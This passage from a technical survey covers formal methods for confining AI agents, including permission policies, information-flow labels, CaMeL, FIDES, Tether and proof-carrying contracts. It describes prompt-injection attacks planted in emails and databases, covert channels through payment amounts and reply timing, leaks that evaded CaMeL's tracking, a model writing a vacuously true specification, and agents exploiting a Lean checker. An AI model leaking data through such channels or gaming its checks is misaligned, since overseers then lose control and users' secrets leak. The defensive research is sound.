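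NVIDIA applies solvers to policies that change while an agent works. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, argues that human review of permissions breaks down at the scale of agents, and draws on earlier work at AWS on proving facts about cloud-access policies. The basic check is for containment, meaning whether the new policy allows anything that the old one did not. NVIDIA's OpenShell includes a prover that verifies what permissions a policy grants.

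### When permissions can change

A solver compares policies that are already written, but predicting where a series of future changes could lead is much harder. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied a table of permissions like Anderson's and commands that change it. Each command checks whether certain permissions are in the table and, if they are, adds or removes permissions, rows or columns. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give another program permission to read it. They asked whether any sequence of commands could put a particular permission in a cell that did not have it.

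They proved that no program can answer this question for every set of commands. The proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a row in the table, permissions stand for the symbols, and commands carry out the machine's moves. The commands add the permission in question exactly when the machine reaches its final state. A general method for predicting permissions would therefore determine whether any given machine reaches that state, which Turing had shown is impossible.

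The proof works only if commands can keep adding rows to the table. If the number of programs and files is fixed, the table has a finite number of possible states, and a computer could in principle check them all. Agents that can create other agents are closer to the unlimited case.

Restricting how permissions spread makes the question easy to answer again. In the *take-grant model*, which Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder analysed in 1977, a program can change permissions in only four ways. If it has the "take" right over another program, it can acquire any right that program has. If it has the "grant" right over another program, it can give that program any right it has itself. It can also create something new with any rights over it, and give up rights it has.

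Suppose the payments assistant can pay from an account and has the grant right over a mail helper, which in turn has the take right over a calendar helper. The calendar helper can get the right to pay, even though nothing has the grant right over it. It first creates a new file, over which it holds both the take and grant rights. The mail helper takes the grant right over the file from the calendar helper. The payments assistant then grants the right to pay to the mail helper, which grants it to the file, and the calendar helper takes it from the file.

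Lipton and Snyder proved that the direction of take and grant rights doesn't matter between active programs. One program can acquire a right that another has if a chain of take or grant rights connects them, and a computer can check for such a chain in time proportional to the size of the diagram. The result assumes that all the programs along the chain cooperate, which is sensible for agents if the developer wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on their goals.

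A developer who needs more flexible permissions can treat each change to the policy as an action that must pass the gate. The gate compares the proposed policy with the current one and blocks any change that would allow a forbidden request. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's result doesn't prevent this, because the gate checks one proposed policy at a time and doesn't have to predict the whole series of changes.

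### Translating a written policy

Most organisations write their policies in ordinary language, and turning them into code by hand is slow. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* hand-coded 23 of the 88 rules in a written policy for agents that handle medical records. Mondl and colleagues had a language model translate the same policy into Cedar. A program rejected drafts with invalid syntax, contradictions or rules that could never apply, and a second language model judged whether each draft matched the original text.

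Mondl and colleagues report that the result covers substantially more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded rules. When they replayed recorded runs, 15 of the rules taken from the policy's text blocked at least one request. The replay can't show whether the model translated the other rules correctly, because those rules blocked nothing. They also had a model copy further rules from the earlier project's software, since the written policy did not contain them.

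The translated rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. This figure measures how strict the rules are, so a policy that refused every change would score 100%. Most of the runs were ordinary medical tasks. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to get confirmation and to restate the patient's details before any change. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks agents could still finish. They warn that developers tend to switch off protection that interferes with the work.

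The syntax checks can't detect a valid rule with the wrong meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark in which language models translated written descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Accuracy may be higher for Cedar rules about single requests, which are simpler than descriptions of whole planning problems. He and colleagues also began with a model's translation, then went through each policy clause by clause to check that the formulas included every rule a gate could enforce. This took a few hours and produced 24 to 41 formulas for each benchmark, but it missed the errors they later found while auditing the results.

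## Controlling where data may go

A gate that checks requests one at a time can approve every step of a leak, such as opening a budget in the confidential folder and then emailing a supplier. The formal folder rule prevents this, but it also blocks harmless messages. To block only the messages that could leak something, the gate has to track which data went into each one.

### Labels on data

*Information-flow control* attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label on to everything derived from that data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that labels most often record confidentiality (who may see the data) and integrity (whether the source is trusted).

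*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out how labels combine. A confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers. If the set *S*<sub>1</sub> may read one document and *S*<sub>2</sub> another, only people in both sets, *S*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>2</sub>, may read a text based on both documents. For integrity, anything that mixes trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. The gate allows a message with label *S* to go to a set of recipients *R* only if every recipient is a permitted reader (*R* ⊆ *S*).

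Suppose that only the user and an accountant may read the budget, and that the assistant compares it with a supplier's public price list:

| Step | Who may read the data | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Open the budget | User, accountant | Allow |
| Open the price list | Anyone | Allow |
| Write a memo comparing them | User, accountant | Allow |
| Email the memo to the accountant | User, accountant | Allow |
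| Email the memo to the supplier | User, accountant | Block |
| Quote the memo in the reference line of a payment to the supplier | User, accountant | Block |
| Ask the supplier for a delivery date | Depends on what the model has read | Allow or block |

The last step is difficult because nobody can trace which parts of the input a language model used. It is safest to assume that the model's output carries the labels of everything it has read. If the model that writes the question has already read the budget, the gate must block the question, even though it mentions only a date. Much of the work on labels for agents therefore aims to keep restricted data away from the model that decides what to do.

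### Comparing two runs

The strictest goal for such a system is noninterference, under which changing a secret never changes what an outsider observes. To state this exactly, let *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> be two possible sets of starting data, and write *d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub> if they agree on everything an outsider may know. Let obs(*d*) be everything the outsider observes when the system runs on *d*. A system that makes no random choices satisfies noninterference if, for all *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>,

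*d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub> implies obs(*d*<sub>1</sub>) = obs(*d*<sub>2</sub>)

The definition compares two runs because a single message can leak information while looking harmless. For example, when a supplier asks for a higher price, the assistant's "yes" reveals something about the budget if a smaller budget would have led it to say "no".

Costa and colleagues use a weaker property called *explicit secrecy*, which requires that the secret not change the data sent within any given sequence of steps. The supplier example passes because one sequence always sends "yes" and the other always sends "no". They argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive for agents, since it would in effect forbid any outward action after the agent has read confidential data.

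Language models also choose their words at random, so two runs on identical data can differ. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) therefore compares the probabilities of what an outsider may observe. Its guarantee, like most of this kind, does not cover what an outsider could learn from a run that never finishes.

### Releasing information on purpose

When an assistant negotiates with a supplier within a user's budget, its replies reveal something about that budget. Useful systems therefore need *declassification*, a deliberate decision to release some confidential information. For example, the user might approve a memo for the supplier, or a policy might permit yes-or-no answers. The equivalent step for integrity is *endorsement*, a decision to treat untrusted data as trusted.

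Costa and colleagues add a data type to each label so that a policy can limit how much information it lets out. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, whereas free text has no such limit. But a supplier who gets truthful answers to 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can work out any whole-euro budget up to a million, because 20 bits can distinguish 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, values. A policy that permits such answers therefore also has to count them.

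It also matters who can trigger a release. If text in a supplier's email can trigger one, the supplier decides what gets out. A policy can prevent this by permitting releases only when no untrusted data has influenced the decision. Garby and colleagues' language has an explicit command for endorsement, which means treating untrusted data as trusted, so that reviewers can find every exception. They proved that endorsing data leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact.

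### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans a task. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison for an agent with two language models. The *privileged* model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads emails or web pages. The *quarantined* model reads them and returns values, but cannot call tools.

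In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledges a flaw that DeepMind researchers found in his design. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The privileged model correctly plans to send one email, but instructions hidden in the latest email can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead of Bob's.

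In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan as a short program before any untrusted text arrives. An interpreter runs the program and records which data each value came from. If a message's recipient address came from an email, the address is untrusted, and a policy can block the message or ask the user unless the address is already on a trusted list.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that trusted information alone determines which sequences of tool calls are possible. Untrusted text can still affect which branch of the plan the program takes. If the plan is to pay an invoice when it is overdue and otherwise to wait, a false date in an email can trigger the payment.

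Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether the guarantee still holds when agents delegate work to one another. They adapted AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions, by dividing each agent's tools among several specialised agents under a coordinator. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 36.1% for GPT-4.1. When every agent ran CaMeL separately, the average fell to 0.2%.

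All the remaining successful attacks exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, a database of job applicants contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The coordinator's privileged model never received that instruction, but its program pasted the text into a message to a notification agent, which treated all of it as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, and no attack succeeded after that.

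These tests used no data policies, so they measured the protection from planning in advance, not from confidentiality labels. They also showed that such planning lowers the completion rate. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL lowered it by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the program could not add a step when the data showed that it needed one.

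CaMeL has no proof that its tracking catches every flow, and Garby and colleagues found that it doesn't. One of their examples is a program that works like this:

1. Set *rich* and *check* to true.
2. If the account balance is above a threshold, set *check* to false.
3. If *check* is true, set *rich* to false.
4. If *rich* is true, email an outsider.

CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program actually changes the variable. With a high balance, step 2 gives *check* a secret label, but step 3 changes nothing, so *rich* stays true and public and the email goes out. With a low balance, step 3 sets *rich* to false and no email goes out. The outsider learns whether the balance is high, although no secret label reached the email.

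Another leak came from software outside the interpreter that reran failed programs. Whether the policy blocked a run could reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated runs could reveal all of it.

Garby and colleagues designed a language, LLMbda, that labels every value and passes the labels on at every step. They proved in Lean that noninterference holds for every LLMbda program that uses no endorsement, including agents that write and run their own code. The proof covers the same interpreter that calls the model. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. Attacks against their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail, because it covers how labels spread but not whether the labels and policies are right.

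### FIDES: labels in the planner

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets an agent plan as it goes. FIDES keeps one label for the conversation so far. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or query a quarantined model about its contents, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. Before each tool call, FIDES checks that no untrusted data has influenced an important action and that confidential data goes only to permitted readers.

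Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce explicit secrecy as well as ordinary safety rules. They assume that the labels are correct, the user's messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy, and the model always gives the same output for the same input. Their analysis does not cover timing.

The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had miscounted. They labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Developers of a real agent don't have a list of future attacks, so they might miss some fields that attackers could use.

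Since the checks alone stopped the attacks, the advantage of FIDES lies in how many tasks it can still complete:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks hardly affected the ordinary agent on travel tasks because the policy let many travel tools run on untrusted data. FIDES did worse on these tasks because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

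A better model can't recover all the lost banking tasks, because many of them ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment by design. The payments assistant would have the same problem with an emailed invoice, which is untrusted text requesting a payment. The payment could go through only if the user confirmed it or a policy endorsed the invoice.

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its software for building agents as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an example attack in which a public bug report contains instructions for an agent to open a file of secrets and post its contents. FIDES lets the agent open the file, then treats the conversation as private and blocks the public post. But if a developer forgets to label a tool's results, FIDES treats them as trusted and public, and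 the protection fails without warning.

Developers can also have FIDES ask the user to approve a blocked action. Willison worries that people who face such requests constantly will start to approve everything, and Anthropic's test of permission requests suggests he is right.

### Tether: labels on files

CaMeL and FIDES depend on tools whose inputs and results a developer has described in advance. Tether, which checks terminal commands, instead infers what each command does from its operating-system calls. It runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds back its network requests and translates the calls into 11 kinds of action. Tether makes the command's changes permanent if the policy allows every action, and discards them otherwise.

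*Tether* gives an example in which an agent uploads a harmless status report to a public site, then copies a confidential list of servers into the report. The report takes on the list's label, so Tether blocks the agent when it repeats the same upload command. Copying a file passes on its label without restricting the agent. But if the agent reads the file's contents, the agent takes on the label too, and so does everything it writes afterwards.

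The researchers wrote the policy in Lean and proved seven properties of it that hold for runs of any length. One is that secret data never leaves the local machine and its network. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them. The proofs apply to the translated actions, so the trusted base includes the translation, the operating system, the tracing software and the network proxy. Random tests and an attacking agent exposed errors in the translation. After the researchers fixed these errors, the attacker's success rate on ten tasks fell from 40% to zero.

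For the main evaluation, the researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of programming and system administration, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. They compared Tether with the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, running on Claude Sonnet 5:

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
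| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The 100% applies only to runs whose actions Tether can model. The evaluation left out runs that used databases or background processes, which Tether can block but not track in detail. It also left out attacks that no rule about data flow could catch, such as malicious changes to a file the agent was allowed to edit. The researchers had also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so a new set of tasks would probably produce more errors.

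### When too much carries a label

System calls don't show which bytes a program used, so if a script reads one file and writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them. A text search through every file on the machine therefore counts as reading all the secrets on it, and Tether then blocks further work. Such reads caused 17 of its 74 false alarms.

In Microsoft's version of FIDES, if the planning model reads one untrusted bug report directly, everything it does for the rest of the run counts as untrusted. Hiding the report in a variable avoids this, but the agent then has to work from summaries.

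False alarms also matter more when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack and Tether's rates stayed the same, Tether would block all 100 attacks in 100,000 runs, along with about 4,700 harmless runs. Only about one block in 48 would stop an attack. Developers dealing with that many false alarms may loosen the labels, and each exception can let a real secret through.

### Covert channels

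Labels also miss information carried by anything other than the data they are attached to. Butler Lampson described this problem in a 1973 note on *confinement*, the task of preventing a program from leaking the data it works on. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) retells his example of a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that sends its owner a bill. The program can hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. Such a hidden route is a *covert channel*. The customer could close this channel by calculating the bill and letting the owner only accept or reject it.

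The payments assistant could use the same trick. Payments of 40.12 and 55.34 euros to one recipient are well within the cap, but their cents together form the PIN 1234. The gate can close this channel by requiring each amount to match an invoice that the assistant can't alter.

The choice among permitted actions can carry information even if every action is harmless. Suppose the assistant may send a supplier any of eight standard, public replies. If the assistant and the supplier have numbered the replies from 000 to 111, each reply conveys three bits. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits, so five replies are enough to send it. Explicit secrecy permits this because the text of each reply doesn't depend on the PIN.

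If the assistant can also choose which of eight agreed minutes to send a reply in, the timing adds three bits, for a total of six bits per reply. Three replies are then enough to leak the PIN. Timing leaks are difficult to remove even from operating-system kernels with proofs of correctness.

Lampson doubted that anyone could guarantee confinement in even moderately complicated systems, and advised reducing the capacity of any channel that had to stay open. The gate could send all replies at a fixed hour and allow only two possible replies, so that each carried at most one bit. Leaking the PIN would then take 14 replies.

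Schroeder de Witt argues that reducing a channel's capacity may not reduce the harm if the sender is a capable agent. An ordinary faulty program does not pick out the most damaging part of a record to leak, but an agent could work out which single fact would do the most harm, such as whether someone has a particular diagnosis, and use the whole channel to send it. The receiver would have to know what the signal meant, but two agents with similar knowledge might settle on the same meaning without agreeing on it beforehand. The argument is theoretical, and Schroeder de Witt does not measure how well current agents could do this.

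The remaining risk therefore depends on the secret as well as the channel. With one reply a day, a PIN would take two weeks to leak in full, and the user could change it in the meantime. But the first day's reply would leak whether the budget is above 9,000 euros.

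## Proving that the gate holds whatever the model outputs

A proof about a gate has to cover every action the model might request, including ones that never came up in testing. Nobody can predict what a language model will request, so the proof assumes the model can return any value of the permitted type and shows that the gate behaves correctly for each one. This is the *arbitrary-output assumption*, which verification tools call "havoc".

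Moon and Varshney express this guarantee in Dafny, the tool that Soteria uses to check plans. They declare the model as a procedure that returns an action but contains no code. With no code to inspect, Dafny accepts a proof only if the rest of the program is correct for every action the procedure could return. If an action is a payment with a recipient and a whole number of cents, the proof has to work for any recipient and any amount.

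A proof that holds for every sequence of requested actions also covers models that plan. A model may choose its actions at random, remember earlier refusals or study the gate's code, but the actions it requests still form one of those sequences.

The drawback is that the proof can't show that the assistant will ever pay a bill, because it can't rely on the model to do anything useful. A model that requested 5,000 euros forever would also be safe, because the gate would refuse every request. The proof also assumes that the gate receives well-formed actions, so a parser must first produce them from the model's text. A parser that misread 10 euros as 100 would harm the user but wouldn't break the cap, because the gate checks the same amount that it sends to the bank.

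### Two requests at the same moment

The proof of the payment cap uses *induction*. The gate's running total starts within the 1,000-euro limit, and no request can take it above that limit. A statement that stays true after every step is an *invariant*. Under the arbitrary-output assumption, each step has to preserve the invariant for every amount from zero upwards.

The induction treats each request as a single step. A real gate reads the total, compares it with the cap, pays and stores the new total, and another request can arrive between any two of these operations. Suppose the plumber has already received 900 euros today, and requests A and B, for 100 euros each, arrive together:

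| Event | Stored total | Paid to the plumber |
|---|---|---|
| A reads the total | 900 | 900 |
| B reads the total | 900 | 900 |
| A passes the check, pays and stores 900 + 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B passes the check, pays and stores 900 + 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The stored total never exceeds 1,000, so an auditor who looked only at the gate's records would find nothing wrong. The induction fails because B's check used a total that was out of date by the time B paid.

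The fix is to reserve the money before paying it. Let *p* be the amount paid and *h* the amount held for payments in progress. To pay an amount *a*, the gate locks both numbers, checks that *p* + *h* + *a* ≤ 1,000, adds *a* to *h*, and releases the lock. It contacts the bank only after these steps. If the bank pays, the gate moves *a* from *h* to *p* in one step. If the bank refuses, the gate subtracts *a* from *h*.

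The new invariant is *p* + *h* ≤ 1,000. Only a reservation can increase the sum, and the gate makes one only after checking that the sum will stay within the limit, so the invariant holds however the steps of different requests are interleaved. Since *h* is never negative, *p* is at most 1,000. In the example, A's reservation brings the sum to 1,000, and the gate rejects B. If the bank doesn't answer, the gate has to keep the reservation, because the payment may still go through.

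Agents that share a computing budget have the same problem. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, compares several ways for three agents to draw on one budget at once. In the faulty version, each agent checks the budget before it calls a language model and records what the call used afterwards. A repaired version uses a lock to check the budget and reserve an amount in one step, then returns the unused part when the call ends. Another version gives each agent its own share, and the compiler rejects any program in which two agents could spend the same share. Splitting the payment cap like this would avoid the shared total, but neither of two assistants with 500 euros each could make a payment of 600.

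Security engineers call this kind of failure "time-of-check to time-of-use". *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that check a file or web page and then act on their copy after the original has changed. One set of defences reduced the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%. The payment cap is easier to protect because the gate controls the total and can lock it, whereas the gate can't stop a website's owner from changing a page.

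### Containment verification

The cap's proof covers a few lines of arithmetic, but a working agent runs on a much larger program. Moon and Varshney connect the two with *containment verification*, a method that describes both the program and a simpler specification as state machines.

Each machine has a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions the model can request, and a set of *boundary events*, such as an instruction to the bank. In state *s*, an action *a* leads to an event *e* and a new state *s*′. When the machine refuses an action, the event is "no effect".

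The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) that every step must satisfy. For the cap, it could require that if *e* pays *b* euros, the total in *s* plus *b* is at most 1,000 and equals the total in *s*′. Because the condition depends on the event *e*, it restricts what the program sends to the bank as well as what it records.

Proving this for the simple machine is easy. To carry the result over to the program, Moon and Varshney use *refinement*, a proof that every step of the program matches a permitted step of the simple machine. Suppose the simple machine stores one total in euros, while the program stores a list of today's payments in cents. Two states match if the list adds up to 100 times the total. Refinement then has three conditions:

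1. The starting states match. Here, an empty list adds up to zero.
2. If two states match and the program takes a step, the simple machine can take a step with the same action that produces a matching event and ends in a matching state. When the program appends 20,000 cents to its list, the simple machine adds 200 euros to its total.
3. If the simple machine's step satisfies its policy, the program's matching step satisfies the program's policy. A total of at most 1,000 euros means a list of at most 100,000 cents.

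Programming errors show up in the second condition. Suppose the program also keeps the sum of its list, in cents, in a 16-bit number, which can't go above 65,535, and uses that sum in its check. After payments of 650 euros, another 10 euros should bring the sum to 66,000, but it wraps round to 464. The program would now allow a payment of 900 euros that the simple machine has to refuse, so the proof fails because the simple machine has no matching step.

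The soundness theorem applies when the simple machine satisfies its policy at every step for every sequence of actions, and the program refines the simple machine. It guarantees that every step of the program then satisfies the program's policy, whichever model supplies the actions.

The proof applies to any run of the program. By the first condition, the two machines start in matching states. By the second, the simple machine can then follow the program step by step, taking the same actions. Every step of the simple machine's run satisfies its policy, because the simple machine is safe for every sequence of actions. By the third condition, each step of the program is therefore safe too. Without the arbitrary-output assumption, someone would have to show that the proof covered the model's own sequence of actions.

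The theorem concerns the program as described by its state machine, which leaves out timing, hardware and concurrent operations. If a developer ran two verified gates on one bank account, the failure with the two 100-euro requests could therefore happen again, and the theorem would still be true. The trusted base also includes the policy, the definitions of matching states and events, Dafny and its compiler, and the assumption that every real effect passes through the program.

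### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. PocketFlow runs an agent as a chart of steps, and the output of each step determines which one comes next. The verified version accepts four kinds of action and enforces three rules. The agent can read files only inside its workspace folder, can call only tools on an approved list, and must stop after a set number of steps.

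Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs and repaired proofs that failed. In four runs on two agents, Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's chart. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Dafny then translated the verified program into Python, and in tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted events.

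Writing such proofs by hand has long been one of the most laborious parts of formal verification, so automating it matters. But PocketFlow is deliberately minimal, and Moon and Varshney name larger frameworks with dozens of kinds of action, such as LangChain, as the next test.

### A specification that forbade nothing

It doesn't matter who wrote a proof if Dafny has checked it. The specification is different, because a language model could write one that is easy to prove and says nothing. Moon and Varshney therefore put each specification through three checks before the final proof:

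- Dafny must be able to read it and find no type errors.
- A version of the proof with its main invariant stripped out must fail. If even that version passes, the specification demands too little.
- A version with a plausible mistake inserted must also fail.

They also hid the program's code from the model while it wrote the safety rule, so that the model couldn't simply describe what the code already did. For comparison, they ran the same process with the code visible.

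One of the two agents retrieved documents, and its safety rule should have limited it to documents on an approved list. The template for writing rules had a list of tool calls but no list of documents. When the model had access to the code, it detected the mismatch and left the list of tool calls permanently empty, which made the rule "every tool call on the list is approved" true in every state. This specification passed all three checks and Dafny proved it, although it placed no limit on which documents the agent could read.

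Logicians call such a statement *vacuously true*. The payments assistant's rule could also be vacuously true if it covered a list called "transfers" while the program recorded its payments elsewhere. The three checks missed the problem because they test the main part of the proof, not whether each separate rule applies to anything.

When the code was hidden, the model used the list of tool calls to represent documents, and the rule did restrict them. This one example is weak evidence that hiding the code prevents the problem in general. Moon and Varshney propose the more direct remedy of checking that every list a rule refers to can contain something in at least one reachable state.

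### Making the agent supply the proof

A different design makes the agent prove that each action is safe. It comes from *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula introduced in 1997. Someone who wants to run a program on another person's computer supplies a proof that the program meets the owner's safety policy, and the owner's machine checks the proof before running it. The untrusted side does the work of finding the proof, which can be hard, while checking it is mechanical. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a variant in which the agent attaches a short cryptographic certificate to an action. The checker can verify the certificate without seeing all the private data behind it.

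*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies Necula's idea to an agent's tool calls. The people involved agree on a formal contract whose clauses must always hold. A program called the Airlock sits between the agent and its tools. For each call, it generates the statement the agent must prove, and it performs the call only if a proof checker accepts the proof.

To write the statement, the Airlock needs a model of each tool that lists every state the call could lead to, including states in the middle of the call. Let C(*s*) mean that the clauses hold in state *s*. The agent sees only part of the state, so it has to prove the following for every active state *s* that satisfies C(*s*) and fits what it can see:

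- The tool's model allows at least one state *s*′ for this call.
- C(*s*′) holds for every state *s*′ that the model allows.

The first line prevents vacuous approval. If the model allowed no states for some call, "every possible state is safe" would be automatically true, and the agent could get the call approved without any guarantee about its effects.

### One call accepted, one refused

In Ciliberto and colleagues' main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The ratings come from a language model whose prompt both sides fixed in advance.

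The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, for 260 euros. The Airlock's statement includes the claim that every booked hotel has a rating of at least 7. This booking would make the claim false because the hotel has no rating yet. No valid proof exists, so the Airlock refuses the call and returns the reason. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, then requests it again and gets the same recorded 5.

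The agent then asks about the Hotel Aurora, which is rated 8, and requests a booking there for 900 euros. It has committed no money so far. Its proof shows that for every possible result of the booking, the total is at most 2,000 euros and the rating is high enough. The checker accepts the proof, and the Airlock makes the booking.

The Airlock did not need to detect the commission. But the clause applies to the recorded rating, so if a misleading description led the rating model to overrate a bad hotel, the hotel would be approved with a correct proof.

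The Airlock has to write the statement itself, because an agent could otherwise submit a valid proof of something irrelevant. Letting the agent supply even the notation is dangerous, because Lean lets users define their own, and an agent could redefine the symbols so that the required statement meant only "true". Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited a Lean submission system in this way.

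### What the contract guarantees

The first guarantee is that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The proof is again an induction over the Airlock's operations, and Ciliberto and colleagues provide a version in Lean. It rests on four assumptions:

- The checker accepts only proofs of true statements.
- Each tool's model includes every state that the real tool can pass through.
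- The Airlock's own control routine, which runs between calls, starts the contract in a state that satisfies the clauses and keeps it in one.
- The Airlock performs one operation at a time, and the call it performs is exactly the one the proof covered.

None of these assumptions is about the agent's goals or skill, although the second fails if the agent can act outside the Airlock. Connecting the recorded state to real money and real hotel rooms requires further assumptions.

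The fourth assumption deals with the two simultaneous requests. The Airlock requires each proof to use information published since the agent's last completed call. If both 100-euro requests relied on a total of 900, the first could go through, but the second proof would then be out of date. The agent would have to start again from a total of 1,000, and no proof would exist for the second request. Each proof must also allow for changes that the control routine or the outside world makes while the agent is preparing it.

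The second guarantee is that the contract, in its standard form, can end in at most one of three ways. It may never start because its conditions aren't met, be settled after the agent proves that the goal has been reached, or be terminated by the Airlock, for instance at a deadline. In the travel example, the agency can't collect its 300-euro fee until three nights are booked and the visa is granted, and the family can't block the payment after that. This guarantee relies on the same assumptions, and the agent may still fail to arrange the trip.

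Ciliberto and colleagues argue that their design allows more safe actions than a fixed policy. A limit of 600 euros a night keeps a three-night trip within budget, but it refuses nights at 900, 500 and 500 euros, which total 1,900 and are also within budget. This comparison is too favourable to their design, because a gate that keeps a running total would also allow all three bookings. For a simple budget, the statement the agent has to prove reduces to the same sum that such a gate would check.

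For clauses that no program can decide in every case, Ciliberto and colleagues prove that any gate that works by a fixed procedure must refuse some safe actions, whereas the Airlock can allow any action for which the agent finds a proof. They report no tests of how often agents can find a proof in time. If an agent can't, the clauses still hold, but the Airlock blocks the action even if it is safe.

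### One theorem for every contract

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, use a fixed gate and prove one theorem that covers every contract in their language. They designed it for agents that look for security flaws in a client's systems, where the same action can be legitimate on one website and a crime on another. The gate allows an action only if it meets five conditions:

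1. Its target is within the agreed scope.
2. The contract permits that kind of action.
3. The contract doesn't explicitly forbid it.
4. The action's cost plus all earlier costs stays within each budget.
5. Any data it is declared to disclose goes to an approved destination.

In their example, the agent may send up to 10,000 read-only requests to a client's websites. One of those sites redirects the agent to a different domain. The gate lets the agent receive the redirect, because the original request was in scope, but blocks the agent's request to the new domain.

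The proof has the same structure as the proof of the cap. An empty record satisfies the contract. If the gate refuses an action, the record doesn't change, and if it allows one, the action has passed all five conditions, so the longer record also satisfies the contract. Lean has checked the proof. With stored running totals, the gate needs only one comparison for each budget and a check of each declared disclosure.

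A developer can therefore write a new contract without proving anything. They can also combine an employer's contract with a user's by taking the stricter limit for each budget. David and colleagues prove that any record that satisfies the combined contract also satisfies both originals, provided both count costs and disclosures the same way. The result would not apply if, for example, only one contract counted bank fees towards the cap.

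The theorem is nearly true by definition, since a record satisfies a contract exactly when each action in it passed the five conditions. Describing each action correctly before the gate sees it is harder, and David and colleagues leave that to whoever builds the system. The list of budgets is also fixed in advance. The payment cap would need a budget for each recipient and day, and a payment to someone missing from the list would have no cap, though the scope condition could still block it.

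### Comparing the designs

*NOMOS* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into verified gates, describes a system called VeriGuard, in which an automatic verifier proves that the policy's code is correct before the agent starts work. At run time, however, a language model translates the agent's data into the inputs that the code expects. If the model translated a payment of 1,100 euros as 110, the verified code would apply the policy correctly to the wrong amount and approve the payment. To extend the arbitrary-output assumption to this system, the proof would have to assume that the translating model can also return anything.

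| Design | Who produces the proof | What software checks, and when | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment verification | The developer, or an AI system working for the developer, for each version of the program | Dafny checks the proof before release, and the program applies fixed rules to each action | The policy, Dafny and its compiler |
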